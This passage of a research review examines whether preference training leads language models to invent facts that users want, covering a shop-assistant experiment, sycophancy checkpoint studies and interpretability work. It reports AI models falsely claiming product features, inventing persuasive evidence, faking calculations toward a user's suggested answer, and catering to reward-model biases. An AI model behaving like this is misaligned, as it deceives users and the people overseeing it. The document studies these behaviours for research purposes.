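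Neither expert raters nor scientific subjects fully explain the difference. *OmniScientist* (2025) also collected votes on answers to research questions, and answers with more citations consistently scored higher, even when they discussed each source only briefly.

The four language models that Hou and colleagues tested as judges couldn't open the sources, and they didn't clearly penalize mismatched citations, whereas the experts did. They were 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer when the researchers scrambled the titles or changed the years in its reference list. Wrong years in the past had a larger effect than years in the future, although a future date proves that something is wrong. Swapping the links between references lowered the preference by only 2 to 4 points. The judges seem to respond more to how a reference looks than to whether it could be real, so an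 invented study with a sensible title and a plausible year might not make them less likely to prefer an answer.

### Which reward the data support

The evidence that raters and reward models favour answers that look complete and confident is stronger than the evidence that they favour the answer the user hopes for. Crowdworkers marked down refusals, and reward models penalized hedges and bare corrections, whatever the user wanted to hear. Many people also rewarded citations that supported nothing. The preference for agreement is real but less consistent. It nearly disappears in Community Alignment, and reward models favoured correction on most of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested.

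This makes completion fit the more likely result of preference training. Directional fit is still possible, because a slight preference for welcome answers could grow during training, and raters may have little else to go on when they can't check the facts. None of these studies asked raters to choose between an invented study that supports the user and one that contradicts the user, so they don't directly test whether rater preferences push fabrications toward the user's view.

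Public reward models would make that comparison easy to run. Researchers could write three answers to a question about the research on Valdorin, one citing invented trials that found a benefit, one citing equally detailed invented trials that found none, and one explaining that nobody has tested it. They could then score all three for a user who hopes it works and for one who hopes it doesn't. If both invented answers beat the honest one by similar margins for both users, the models reward completeness. If the invented answer that scores higher is the one each user hopes for, the models reward the wanted answer. Human raters could judge the same answers with and without time to look up the trials, which would show how much of either preference remains after checking.

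## The same models before and after preference training

Preference data show what raters reward, but not how much of it a model learns. Researchers can find that out by giving a model the same requests before and after preference training, as Liang and colleagues did with the shopping assistant described earlier.

### A shop assistant with incomplete notes

In the Marketplace experiment, Liang and colleagues had a model play a customer-service assistant for an online shop. The shopper and the assistant both see three products and their prices, but only the assistant sees notes on eight features of each product. The shopper says that one feature is essential, such as an OLED screen on a television, and asks which products have it.

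The researchers took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and wrote three versions of its notes, with the required feature present in one, absent in another and unspecified in the third. They chose the cheapest product because getting the feature at the lowest price would please the shopper most. A second language model classified each reply by whether the assistant claimed the feature was present, claimed it was absent, or left the matter uncertain.

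The preference training comes from an earlier paper by the same team, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper. It talked to the assistant, decided whether to buy something, and then picked the better of two such conversations without seeing the notes or learning whether the product met its needs. The team used 10,000 of these comparisons to train two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They tried both DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method.

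The table shows the percentage of replies of each kind before and after this training.

| Model | Feature in the notes | Claimed present | Left uncertain | Claimed absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Present | 87.5 → 97.8 | 8.8 → 1.0 | 3.7 → 1.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | Unspecified | 20.9 → 84.5 | 62.3 → 9.7 | 16.8 → 5.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Absent | 11.8 → 67.9 | 26.3 → 6.3 | 61.9 → 25.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Present | 76.5 → 94.5 | 16.9 → 2.4 | 6.6 → 3.1 |
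| Llama 2 7B | Unspecified | 22.3 → 79.1 | 61.7 → 10.9 | 16.0 → 10.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | Absent | 18.8 → 70.9 | 39.7 → 5.5 | 41.5 → 23.6 |

When the feature was unspecified, Llama 3 fabricated an answer, either claiming or denying the feature, in 37.7% of replies before preference training and 90.3% afterwards. The ratio of claims to denials rose from 1.2 to 14.6.

Relative to abstentions, Llama 3's unwelcome fabrications became 2.2 times as common after preference training, which suggests that the training favoured a definite answer even when it was bad news. On the same measure, its welcome fabrications became 26 times as common. The training therefore increased completion fit, but it had a larger effect in pushing answers toward what the shopper wanted. If we treat the training as ideal and apply the earlier formula, a welcome fabrication received about 2.5β more reward than an unwelcome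 one, which in turn received about 0.8β more than an abstention. Llama 2 followed the same pattern, with factors of 3.5 for unwelcome fabrications and 20 for welcome ones.

When the notes listed a feature as absent, Llama 3 still claimed it in 67.9% of replies after preference training, up from 11.8% before. Ignorance can't explain these false claims, because the right answer was in the prompt. The effect was only somewhat larger when the notes didn't specify the feature, with the odds of a false claim growing about 21-fold instead of about 16-fold.

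Some of the claims may have been optimistic guesses rather than flat assertions. In one published example, the notes don't specify whether any of three televisions has HDR, a display feature. In Llama 3's reply after training, two of them "are likely to have HDR capability" and "might" meet the shopper's requirement. The judge had to place replies like this in one of the three categories.

### Whether beliefs changed along with claims

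The models could have made more false claims because training confused them about the products, or because their claims no longer depended on what they took to be true. To distinguish these, Liang and colleagues asked the models separately whether each product had the feature and used the probability of a "yes" as the model's belief. They compared beliefs with claims using the index mentioned earlier, 1 − |r|, where

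r = ((mean belief when claiming the feature − mean belief when denying it) / s) × √(q(1 − q))

Here s is the standard deviation of the beliefs and q is the share of positive claims. After training, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), which Liang and colleagues interpret as growing indifference to truth.

But the index can also rise because r depends on q. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims a feature whenever its belief is above 0.5. Then r is 0.87 and the index is 0.13. If training lowers the cutoff to 0.1, r falls to 0.52 and the index rises to 0.48. That is a bigger increase than the one in the experiment, yet the model's beliefs still determine every claim it makes. A higher index can therefore mean that a model still uses evidence but needs less of it to claim a feature.

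Comparing replies at similar levels of belief is more informative. After training, the models claimed the feature more often at the same level of belief, and the increase was greatest where belief was low. If training had only convinced the models that the products had these features, they would have claimed them about as often as before at each level of belief. The result supports Liang and colleagues' conclusion that training changed what the models reported more than what they could read in the notes, but it doesn't rule out some change in belief as well.

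The measure of belief is rough because the question allowed only "yes" or "no". A model that correctly treated the feature as unspecified could show this only by splitting its probability between the two answers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

### What happened when the shopper learned the outcome first

In the training described so far, the simulated shopper judged the conversation before learning whether the purchase was any good. Liang and colleagues also trained versions for which the shopper learned this first. They scored the results by how well the shopper's decision turned out: −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with higher scores the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

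When Llama 2 was trained with PPO on immediate satisfaction, shoppers using it averaged −0.71. When it was trained instead on ratings they gave after learning the outcome, they averaged +0.18. With DPO, the averages were −0.51 and +0.18. Each comparison used the same model and training method, so the harm depended on rewarding answers before shoppers knew the outcome, not on preference training alone.

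The team also tested the trained assistants on 200 people recruited online. Before learning the outcome, participants rated the two assistants about equally, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate satisfaction and 3.69 to the other. Once they knew whether they had bought the right thing, they rated the first 2.65 and the second 3.71. They regretted 64% of decisions made with the first assistant and 23% of those made with the second.

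A rater who reads three invented Valdorin trials without looking them up is like a shopper judging a product before opening the box. This suggests having raters check the references first, since they would then have no reason to reward invented ones.

### Pleasing the shopper or praising the product

In the Marketplace experiment, "yes" was always both the answer the shopper wanted and the one that made the product sound better. The results would therefore look the same whether the assistant had learned to tell shoppers what they hoped to hear or had only become more enthusiastic about the products. If enthusiasm is the explanation, the assistant should also exaggerate features that nobody asked about.

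Liang and colleagues scored only the requested feature, but they printed three conversations with Llama 3 after training. In one, the shopper needs a microwave with a quick-start button. The assistant says all three microwaves have one, although the notes leave this unspecified for the cheapest. It then describes several other features correctly and points out that one microwave lacks inverter technology. In the conversation about HDR, it gets the screen sizes, refresh rate and connections right.

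The third conversation is more mixed. The shopper needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, and the assistant recommends the cheapest vacuum, whose filter type is unspecified. It correctly describes the vacuum as corded and bagless, but leaves out that it is heavy and noisy. It also says the vacuum is popular with customers, which nothing in the notes supports.

Nearly all the listed features that the shopper didn't ask about match the notes, which is some evidence against blanket exaggeration. But there are only three conversations, and Liang and colleagues chose them to illustrate misleading language. The omissions and the invented popularity also suggest some general salesmanship. In the team's analysis, true but misleading statements became more harmful after training. Each reply containing one was associated with a drop of 0.89 in the shopper's score, compared with 0.49 before training.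 The drop for unverified claims stayed about the same (0.53, down from 0.58).

Unverified claims rose by 55.6% in the Marketplace scenarios, but by only about 9.4% on a broader set of 2,400 advice scenarios and 4.2% on political questions. If the model had become optimistic about everything, the increase should have been larger on the advice questions, many of which also concerned products and services.

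The Marketplace assistant's sales role may have strengthened the effect, but it can't explain the change by itself because the assistant had the same role before and after training. In a separate test without training, Liang and colleagues told models that they served both a user and an institution whose interests conflicted, and unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also found the same combination of higher satisfaction and worse outcomes with restaurants and online courses, though the assistant was recommending something there too.

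Comparing shoppers with opposite wishes would distinguish between the two explanations. For example, some shoppers want a television without smart features. If the notes don't say whether a television has them, an assistant that praises its products should still say it does, while one that tries to please such a shopper should say it doesn't.

### Invented evidence for wrong answers

In an earlier experiment that didn't involve sales, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained a Llama 2 7B model to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. They then applied preference training with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. The model got no better at the task, but its wrong answers became more persuasive. On questions that both versions got wrong, people with three minutes to decide accepted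 46.7% of the answers given before preference training and 70.2% of those given after. Preference training with a reward model built for the task produced a similar rise, from 41.0% to 65.1%.

Both versions tended to invent evidence. Before preference training, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but afterwards evaluators found them more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The fabrications supported whichever option the model had picked, and the evaluators weren't hoping for either, so the experiment is about how persuasive fabrications are and doesn't test whether they follow the user's wishes.

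Even that finding is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the passages. The model in training was given only the first 482 tokens of passages that average about 5,000, so 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Since the process had no way to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training could only reward arguments that sounded good.

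Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the experiment with the full passages, using the newer Llama 3.1 and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward while its answers got worse. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, it learned little beyond guessing, though the original problem didn't return. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or test the other reward model.

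The faulty setup resembles the Valdorin case in that the model lacked the facts and the source of reward couldn't check them. But the result disappeared with a newer model and a few other changes, so it is weak evidence about how such cases usually turn out.

### Training for warmth

Developers can make a model more accommodating without any ratings. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 real exchanges to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate these replies, and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

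The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness without stating a false belief.

Other tests suggest that the warmth itself was responsible. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Instructing the two models in the prompt to be warm had a similar effect, but it was weaker and less consistent.

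The training examples never rewarded agreement with a false belief, yet the warm models agreed with false beliefs more often. They made about 11 points more errors when the user stated a false belief and about 7 points more when the user expressed no view, so the false belief accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points. The study shows that imitation alone can make a model less truthful and more agreeable. It doesn't measure whether fabrications lean toward what the user seems to want, because the tests counted misremembered facts, agreement with the user and inventions alike as wrong answers.

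### Agreement at each stage of training

The strongest evidence against blaming preference training comes from models whose developers released a checkpoint from each training stage. The table gives the percentage scores from *Don't Blame The Preferences* for three such families on the three benchmarks mentioned earlier. Higher scores mean more sycophancy. A correct answer counts as abandoned if the model drops it when the user argues against it. The final versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

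| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandoned correct answers | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandoned correct answers | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shared opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Shared opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
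| Shared opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protected self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Protected self-image | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Protected self-image | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, three of which involved OLMo 3. The falls nearly cancelled the rises, so the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. The largest rise after SFT was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, and it came in the stage that followed preference training.

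The SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the same models did after preference training, but that figure somewhat overstates how much of the sycophancy was already present. On the opinion benchmark, a model that ignored the user's view would still agree with it about half the time, so only the part of the score above 50% indicates sycophancy. Counting only that part, Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint was 83% as sycophantic as the later model.

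The study also scored training examples by how strongly they activated an internal pattern associated with agreeing with the user. SFT and preference data scored about equally on average, and the developers had used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. But in all three families, the preferred responses scored higher than the rejected ones. Preference training works on that difference, so the number of examples is weak evidence of which stage had more influence.

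Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 models. In one of their examples, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict so every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then stated the opposite opinion, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark.

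Most models already changed their verdicts under pressure before SFT or preference training began. In OLMo 3 7B, an opposing opinion initially made the model abandon its verdict 24 percentage points more often than a neutral remark did. The gap rose to 59 points within 2,000 steps after the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, the main rise came at SFT, from 10 points to 27. Across 29 of the models, the gap typically changed by 11 points between the base model and the released version, rising in some models and falling in others.

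The type of pressure also matters. Yao and colleagues' base models all deferred to suggested answers. But according to Huang and Cai's summary of that study, the base models that could be measured rarely gave up their own correct answer when a user merely challenged it. Models started giving in to such challenges after later training.

These averages can hide changes on particular questions. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint could predict which questions would make the released model give in, beyond what could be predicted from its answers without pressure. A score of 0 means the checkpoint added nothing, and 1 means perfect prediction. No pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 3 7B scored above 0.15. For the Instruct version, the SFT checkpoint scored 0.53 and the DPO checkpoint 0.92. For the Think version, the scores were 0.89 and 0.91. Preference training therefore seems to have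 had a large effect on which questions make Instruct give in and very little effect for Think, although neither model's average changed much.

Models built from the same base can respond quite differently to an opposing opinion. On the story about the peanuts, such an opinion raised Hermes 3's chance of abandoning its verdict from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own assistant, built from the same version of Llama, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

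### Why the studies disagree

In the Marketplace experiment, preference training greatly increased false claims, but in the checkpoint studies it barely changed average sycophancy. One reason is that the checkpoint studies measured flattering advice and agreement with the user's answers and opinions, whereas the Marketplace shop assistant had to supply a fact of its own.

In the *RLHS* paper, Liang and colleagues also gave Llama 3 a general sycophancy test, which measures how much a model's answers shift with the user's preferences. Training on immediate satisfaction moved the score only from 0.685 to 0.700. In the shop, the same kind of training raised the rate of fabricated claims that a feature was present by more than 60 percentage points. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small change on a sycophancy test doesn't rule out a large change in what a model invents.

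The training also differed from ordinary preference training. All 10,000 Marketplace comparisons involved a shopper who wanted something and an assistant whose claims the shopper couldn't check, so a welcome falsehood nearly always received a higher reward than a disappointing truth. Ordinary preference data cover many tasks, often with answers that raters can verify, and they favour agreement only slightly. The experiment shows that preference training can produce directional fit when the reward favours it, but not how often ordinary training rewards welcome fabrications or how much of the effect would remain in larger models.

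Running the Marketplace test on the released checkpoints of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 would help close this gap. If preference training on these models' ordinary data raised the ratio of welcome to unwelcome fabrications, the problem would extend beyond Liang and colleagues' unusual reward. If the ratio was already high after SFT, researchers would have to look for a cause in SFT or earlier.

Even if the tendency appeared before preference training, that wouldn't completely rule out preference training as a cause, because the stages aren't independent. Many of the SFT examples in these recipes came from leading commercial models that had already gone through preference training. If those models had learned to please raters, new models could learn the same habits by imitating them, and a checkpoint comparison would attribute the result to SFT. Even a base model may not be a clean starting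 point, because pretraining can include instruction data, as OLMo 3's did.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges this possible influence but couldn't measure it. As a first check, the researchers scored a separate collection, Stanford Human Preferences, which activated the sycophancy pattern less than either the SFT or the preference data. This may mean that model-written examples are more sycophantic, but the collections also differ in topic and style. A better test would repeat SFT on the same prompts using answers written by people, like those OpenAI's contractors wrote for InstructGPT, and compare the result with a model trained on a commercial assistant's answers.

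## What has been found inside the models

Comparing checkpoints can show when a model starts to favor answers the user seems to want, but not what inside the model causes this. Researchers have therefore looked for the parts of a model that are active when it makes something up and the parts that are active when it gives in to a user. If the same parts are active in both cases, training that strengthens one behavior could strengthen the other, even if no rater rewarded a fabrication.

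Even if the same parts of a model contribute to making up studies and to agreeing with false claims, that wouldn't prove that the model shapes its fabrications to please the user. In both cases, the model goes ahead when it should object. A part that only made objections less likely would contribute to both, but a user who believed a claim and one who doubted it would still get the same made-up study. For the model to fit its fabrications to what each user wants, something in it has to carry information about what the user hopes for and affect what the model makes up.

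### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of *neurons*, small units whose activity depends on the text so far. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched six open models for neurons whose activity predicts a false answer. They asked each model trivia questions, repeating each question ten times, and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without saying "I don't know". They then had GPT-4o mark the words that contained the answer, so that they could separate neuron activity on those words from activity on phrases such as "The answer is".

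For each neuron, they calculated

contribution = size of the neuron's output ÷ size of its layer's total output

and averaged it over the answer words. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the answer words of wrong responses from those of right responses and from all the other words. The classifier gives each neuron's contribution a weight and adds up the results. Its training minimizes

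prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights)

The second term penalizes every nonzero weight, so most weights end up at exactly zero. The neurons with a positive weight, between 1 and 35 in every 100,000, are called H-neurons (H for hallucination).

The table shows how accurately classifiers sorted new responses into hallucinated and faithful ones, using either the H-neurons or the same number of random neurons. The last two columns cover questions about things that don't exist, such as the maker of an imaginary medicine.

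| Model | Trivia, random neurons (%) | Trivia, H-neurons (%) | Nonexistent things, random neurons (%) | Nonexistent things, H-neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

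The trivia results can't show whether a neuron is linked to inventing an answer or to not knowing one. The model knew the answers to one set of questions and not to the other, and neither set included abstentions. A neuron that responds to unfamiliar subjects would therefore be selected as easily as one that pushes the model to answer anyway. The questions about nonexistent things are more informative, because every name is unfamiliar and the alternative to inventing is to abstain. The H-neurons did well on these questions in five of the six models, but in Llama 3.1 8B they did worse than randomly chosen neurons.

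### Turning the neurons up and down

To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by a factor between 0 (silenced) and 3 (tripled) while the model was running. They asked the altered models questions with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers, and questions to be answered from a passage containing a false claim. They also challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and made harmful requests wrapped in text designed to get past the models' safeguards.

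In general, the models went along with all four more often as the factor increased. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of the factor, raising it from 0 (silenced) to 3 (tripled activity) adds only about 9 points for the smaller models and 7 for the larger ones. Some curves did not rise steadily. For example, Gemma 3 4B gave in to the challenge more often at first as the factor increased, then less often.

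Gao and colleagues call the shared tendency *over-compliance*, which means satisfying requests at the expense of truth, safety or integrity. On this view, a model that invents an answer to an unanswerable question is prioritizing the user's expectation of an answer over admitting ignorance. They compare this to people lying to make a good impression.

A simpler possibility is that tripling the activity of any neurons damages a model, and that damaged models object less. Gao and colleagues compared H-neurons with random neurons for prediction, but they don't describe scaling random neurons as a control. The passage results are some evidence against this explanation, because complying meant correctly picking the answer the passage supported, and amplification generally made this more common. But a model that had lost some of its own knowledge might also rely more on the passage.

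Even if the effect is specific to these neurons, over-compliance in this sense is closer to completion fit than to directional fit. None of the four tests lets the model choose between an invention the user would welcome and one the user wouldn't. The challenge comes closest, but the user says only that the answer is wrong, not which answer they would prefer. Scaling the H-neurons in Liang and colleagues' shop assistant would be a better test, because it would show whether the ratio of claimed to denied features rises or only the number of fabrications does.

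Gao and colleagues also applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the base versions of the same models. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was well above 0.5 for all six models and exceeded 0.86 on trivia for the two Mistral models. The H-neurons' weights also generally changed less than those of other neurons between the base model and the assistant.

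The signal that predicts wrong answers therefore exists before SFT or preference training. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that prediction alone leads to errors. But Gao and colleagues didn't scale the neurons in base models, so they didn't show that the neurons already affected compliance there. Later training could also change how the rest of the model responds to these neurons while barely changing the neurons.

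### What the re-examination left standing

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The classifiers used between two and nine of 348,160 neurons. For Gemma, they reached an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on a set of ordinary web questions. The neurons therefore do carry a predictive signal, at least for trivia and biomedical questions.

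There is less support for the claim that these particular neurons are special. When many neurons rise and fall together, a classifier penalized for every weight is known to keep one of them, more or less arbitrarily, and drop the rest. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that wasn't selected. With a different penalty, which spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked among the top neurons. Cavus and colleagues also repeated the selection on resampled data. On average, two selections shared 45% to 69% of their combined neurons, depending on the dataset. No neuron was selected in all three datasets.

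The researchers also scaled the neurons, this time adding a control in which they scaled random neurons from the same layers instead. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the control in the last column.

| Model and questions | Silenced | Unchanged | Doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 47.2 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 47.7 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

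Cavus and colleagues conclude that the H-neurons as a group affect the answers, because silencing them lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount in both models. But the effect is very small. In Gemma, silencing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while silencing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. In MedGemma, silencing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as silencing the H-neurons lowered it.

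Silencing "hallucination neurons" produced fewer correct answers, perhaps partly because the grading treated refusals as wrong. A model that guessed less would lose its lucky guesses and get no credit for admitting ignorance, so lower accuracy is compatible with less over-compliance. Gao and colleagues had also chosen their λ partly to keep trivia performance high when the neurons were silenced, whereas Cavus and colleagues used a fixed setting.

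The re-examination measured only accuracy, so it neither confirms nor refutes the over-compliance reading, which still depends on the original scaling curves. The finding that the neurons belong to larger groups doesn't contradict that reading, because a whole group could cause the behaviour. But it does mean that researchers can't assume silencing a handful of neurons will remove the behaviour.

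Two studies together suggest that the signal is shared across factual questions but not across every kind of mistake. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers on six tasks in five small models. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task a classifier was trained on and only 0.563 on the others. But their tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, where a "hallucination" is just a wrong label. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer among three sets of factual questions, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87.

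### A default of not answering

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, produced particular answers. A single neuron often has several unrelated roles, so they built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million *features*, units that more often represent one recognizable idea. They traced which features influenced which in the copy, then tested their findings by strengthening or weakening features in the real model.

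When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologized and said it had no record of such a person. Through tracing, the researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default whenever Claude is talking with a user. A familiar name turns them off. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude replied "Basketball". When the researchers artificially turned on the known-answer features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

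The same pathway can fail without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Some known-answer features were active, apparently because the name was familiar, even though Claude didn't have the answer. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors, without any suppression.

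The pathway affects whether Claude answers at all. In this explanation, invention starts with a mistaken signal that Claude knows enough, and the user's hopes play no part. If the familiar subject of sleep supplements suppressed the "can't answer" features, such a mistake could explain completion fit in the Valdorin case, although nobody has tested this. The mistake wouldn't explain why the invented trials were favourable.

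The pathway also suggests that later training can reduce fabrication. When the researchers removed the conversation format and had Claude continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote that he plays pickleball. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to training that discourages the assistant from guessing. However, both responses came from the same finished model, so the comparison shows that the format has an effect but not which training stage caused it.

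### Working backward from the user's answer

The clearest internal evidence of a fabrication shaped by the user comes from an arithmetic problem. Claude was asked to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, but it can't compute that cosine directly. In one version, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Tracing showed that Claude worked backward from the 4 and the multiplication by 5 to get 0.8, which it presented as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, Claude's answer moved away from 0.8.

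The true cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so the 0.8 could be the result of rounding. The researchers therefore varied the user's suggested answer, and each time Claude's working changed to reach the new number. They also tried an easy square root, which Claude could calculate, and it gave the right answer whatever the user suggested.

Without a suggestion, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the tracing showed no sign of a real calculation. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", borrowing from Frankfurt as Liang and colleagues do. Claude therefore produced false working in both versions, which is completion fit, but it shaped that working toward a particular answer only when the user suggested one.

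This is very close to an opposed-request test, and the square root case shows that the effect depended on Claude not knowing the answer. But the user stated a belief rather than a hope. Someone who has worked out a sum by hand offers evidence about the answer, so it was reasonable for Claude to guess 4. The fabrication was presenting 0.8 as the result of a calculation. Conditioning could also produce this, because a worked solution that ends at the stated answer is a likely continuation of the prompt.

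The tracing can't show which explanation is right. It doesn't explain the model's attention, the process that moves information between words, so it doesn't show why Claude used the suggested answer. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features related to sycophancy or to using hints might be involved. A useful variation would use a prompt in which the user hopes the answer is 4 for a private reason but doesn't claim to know it. The researchers also examined only the finished model, so they couldn't tell whether preference training had strengthened this behavior.

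They did examine a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to act as if it wanted to please. It had learned from fictional documents that reward models have certain odd biases, such as scoring poems higher when they end with a verse about the poem itself. Its developers then trained it to cater to some of these biases, and it began catering to others that they had never rewarded. A feature representing the supposed biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features lowered the chance of an unrequested extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

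This shows that training can produce a general habit of catering to a grader, with an identifiable internal cause. Ordinary preference training doesn't include documents describing the raters' tastes, though, and adding an unneeded verse is different from fabricating a fact. The same model had also been trained directly to satisfy a taste for chocolate in recipes, and it added chocolate mostly through a separate, narrower mechanism. Fabrications that suit users could likewise come from many narrow habits rather than one general tendency to please.

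### Whether the directions overlap

Other researchers look for patterns across a whole layer. A layer's activity at any moment is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find a *persona vector*, they average the layer's activity while the model displays a trait, then subtract the average while it displays the opposite. The result is a direction in that space, and adding it to the model's activity steers the model toward the trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, with separate ones for sycophancy and hallucination.

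One obvious way to compare the two directions is by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. But the result may depend on which kind of sycophancy the researchers use. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) built one direction for giving in on facts and another for giving in on opinions. The similarity between them was 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B, so Llama may not have a single sycophancy direction.

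Two directions can also have related effects even when their similarity is low. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), directions for roles such as a sceptic were nearly perpendicular to one built specifically from sycophancy examples, with absolute similarities below 0.17. Yet steering with the role directions was about as effective as steering with the sycophancy direction.

Testing how one trait's direction affects another trait is therefore more informative. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shifting the Gradient*, a study of how to stop models from picking up bad traits from training data. One method adds a trait's vector to the model's activity during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

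After training on sycophantic responses, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 94.1 out of 100 for sycophancy. Adding the sycophancy vector during training reduced this to 56.2, and adding the "evil" vector at a higher strength reduced it to 59.2. The sycophancy vector had much less effect on evil. After training on evil responses, the model scored 91.7 for evil, and a strong dose of the sycophancy vector lowered this only to 81.4. The connection between two traits can evidently be stronger in one direction than the other, which a single similarity figure can't show.

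Grant and colleagues also studied hallucination, but ran this cross-test only on evil and sycophancy. The hallucination vector gave weak protection even against its own trait, lowering the score from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 99.2 to 98.5 in Qwen3 4B. A single direction may therefore capture little of what a model learns from made-up answers. It is also unclear whether the vector represents unprompted fabrication, because researchers make the examples for these vectors by prompting a model to display the trait, and the model's internal state may differ when it makes things up without being told to.

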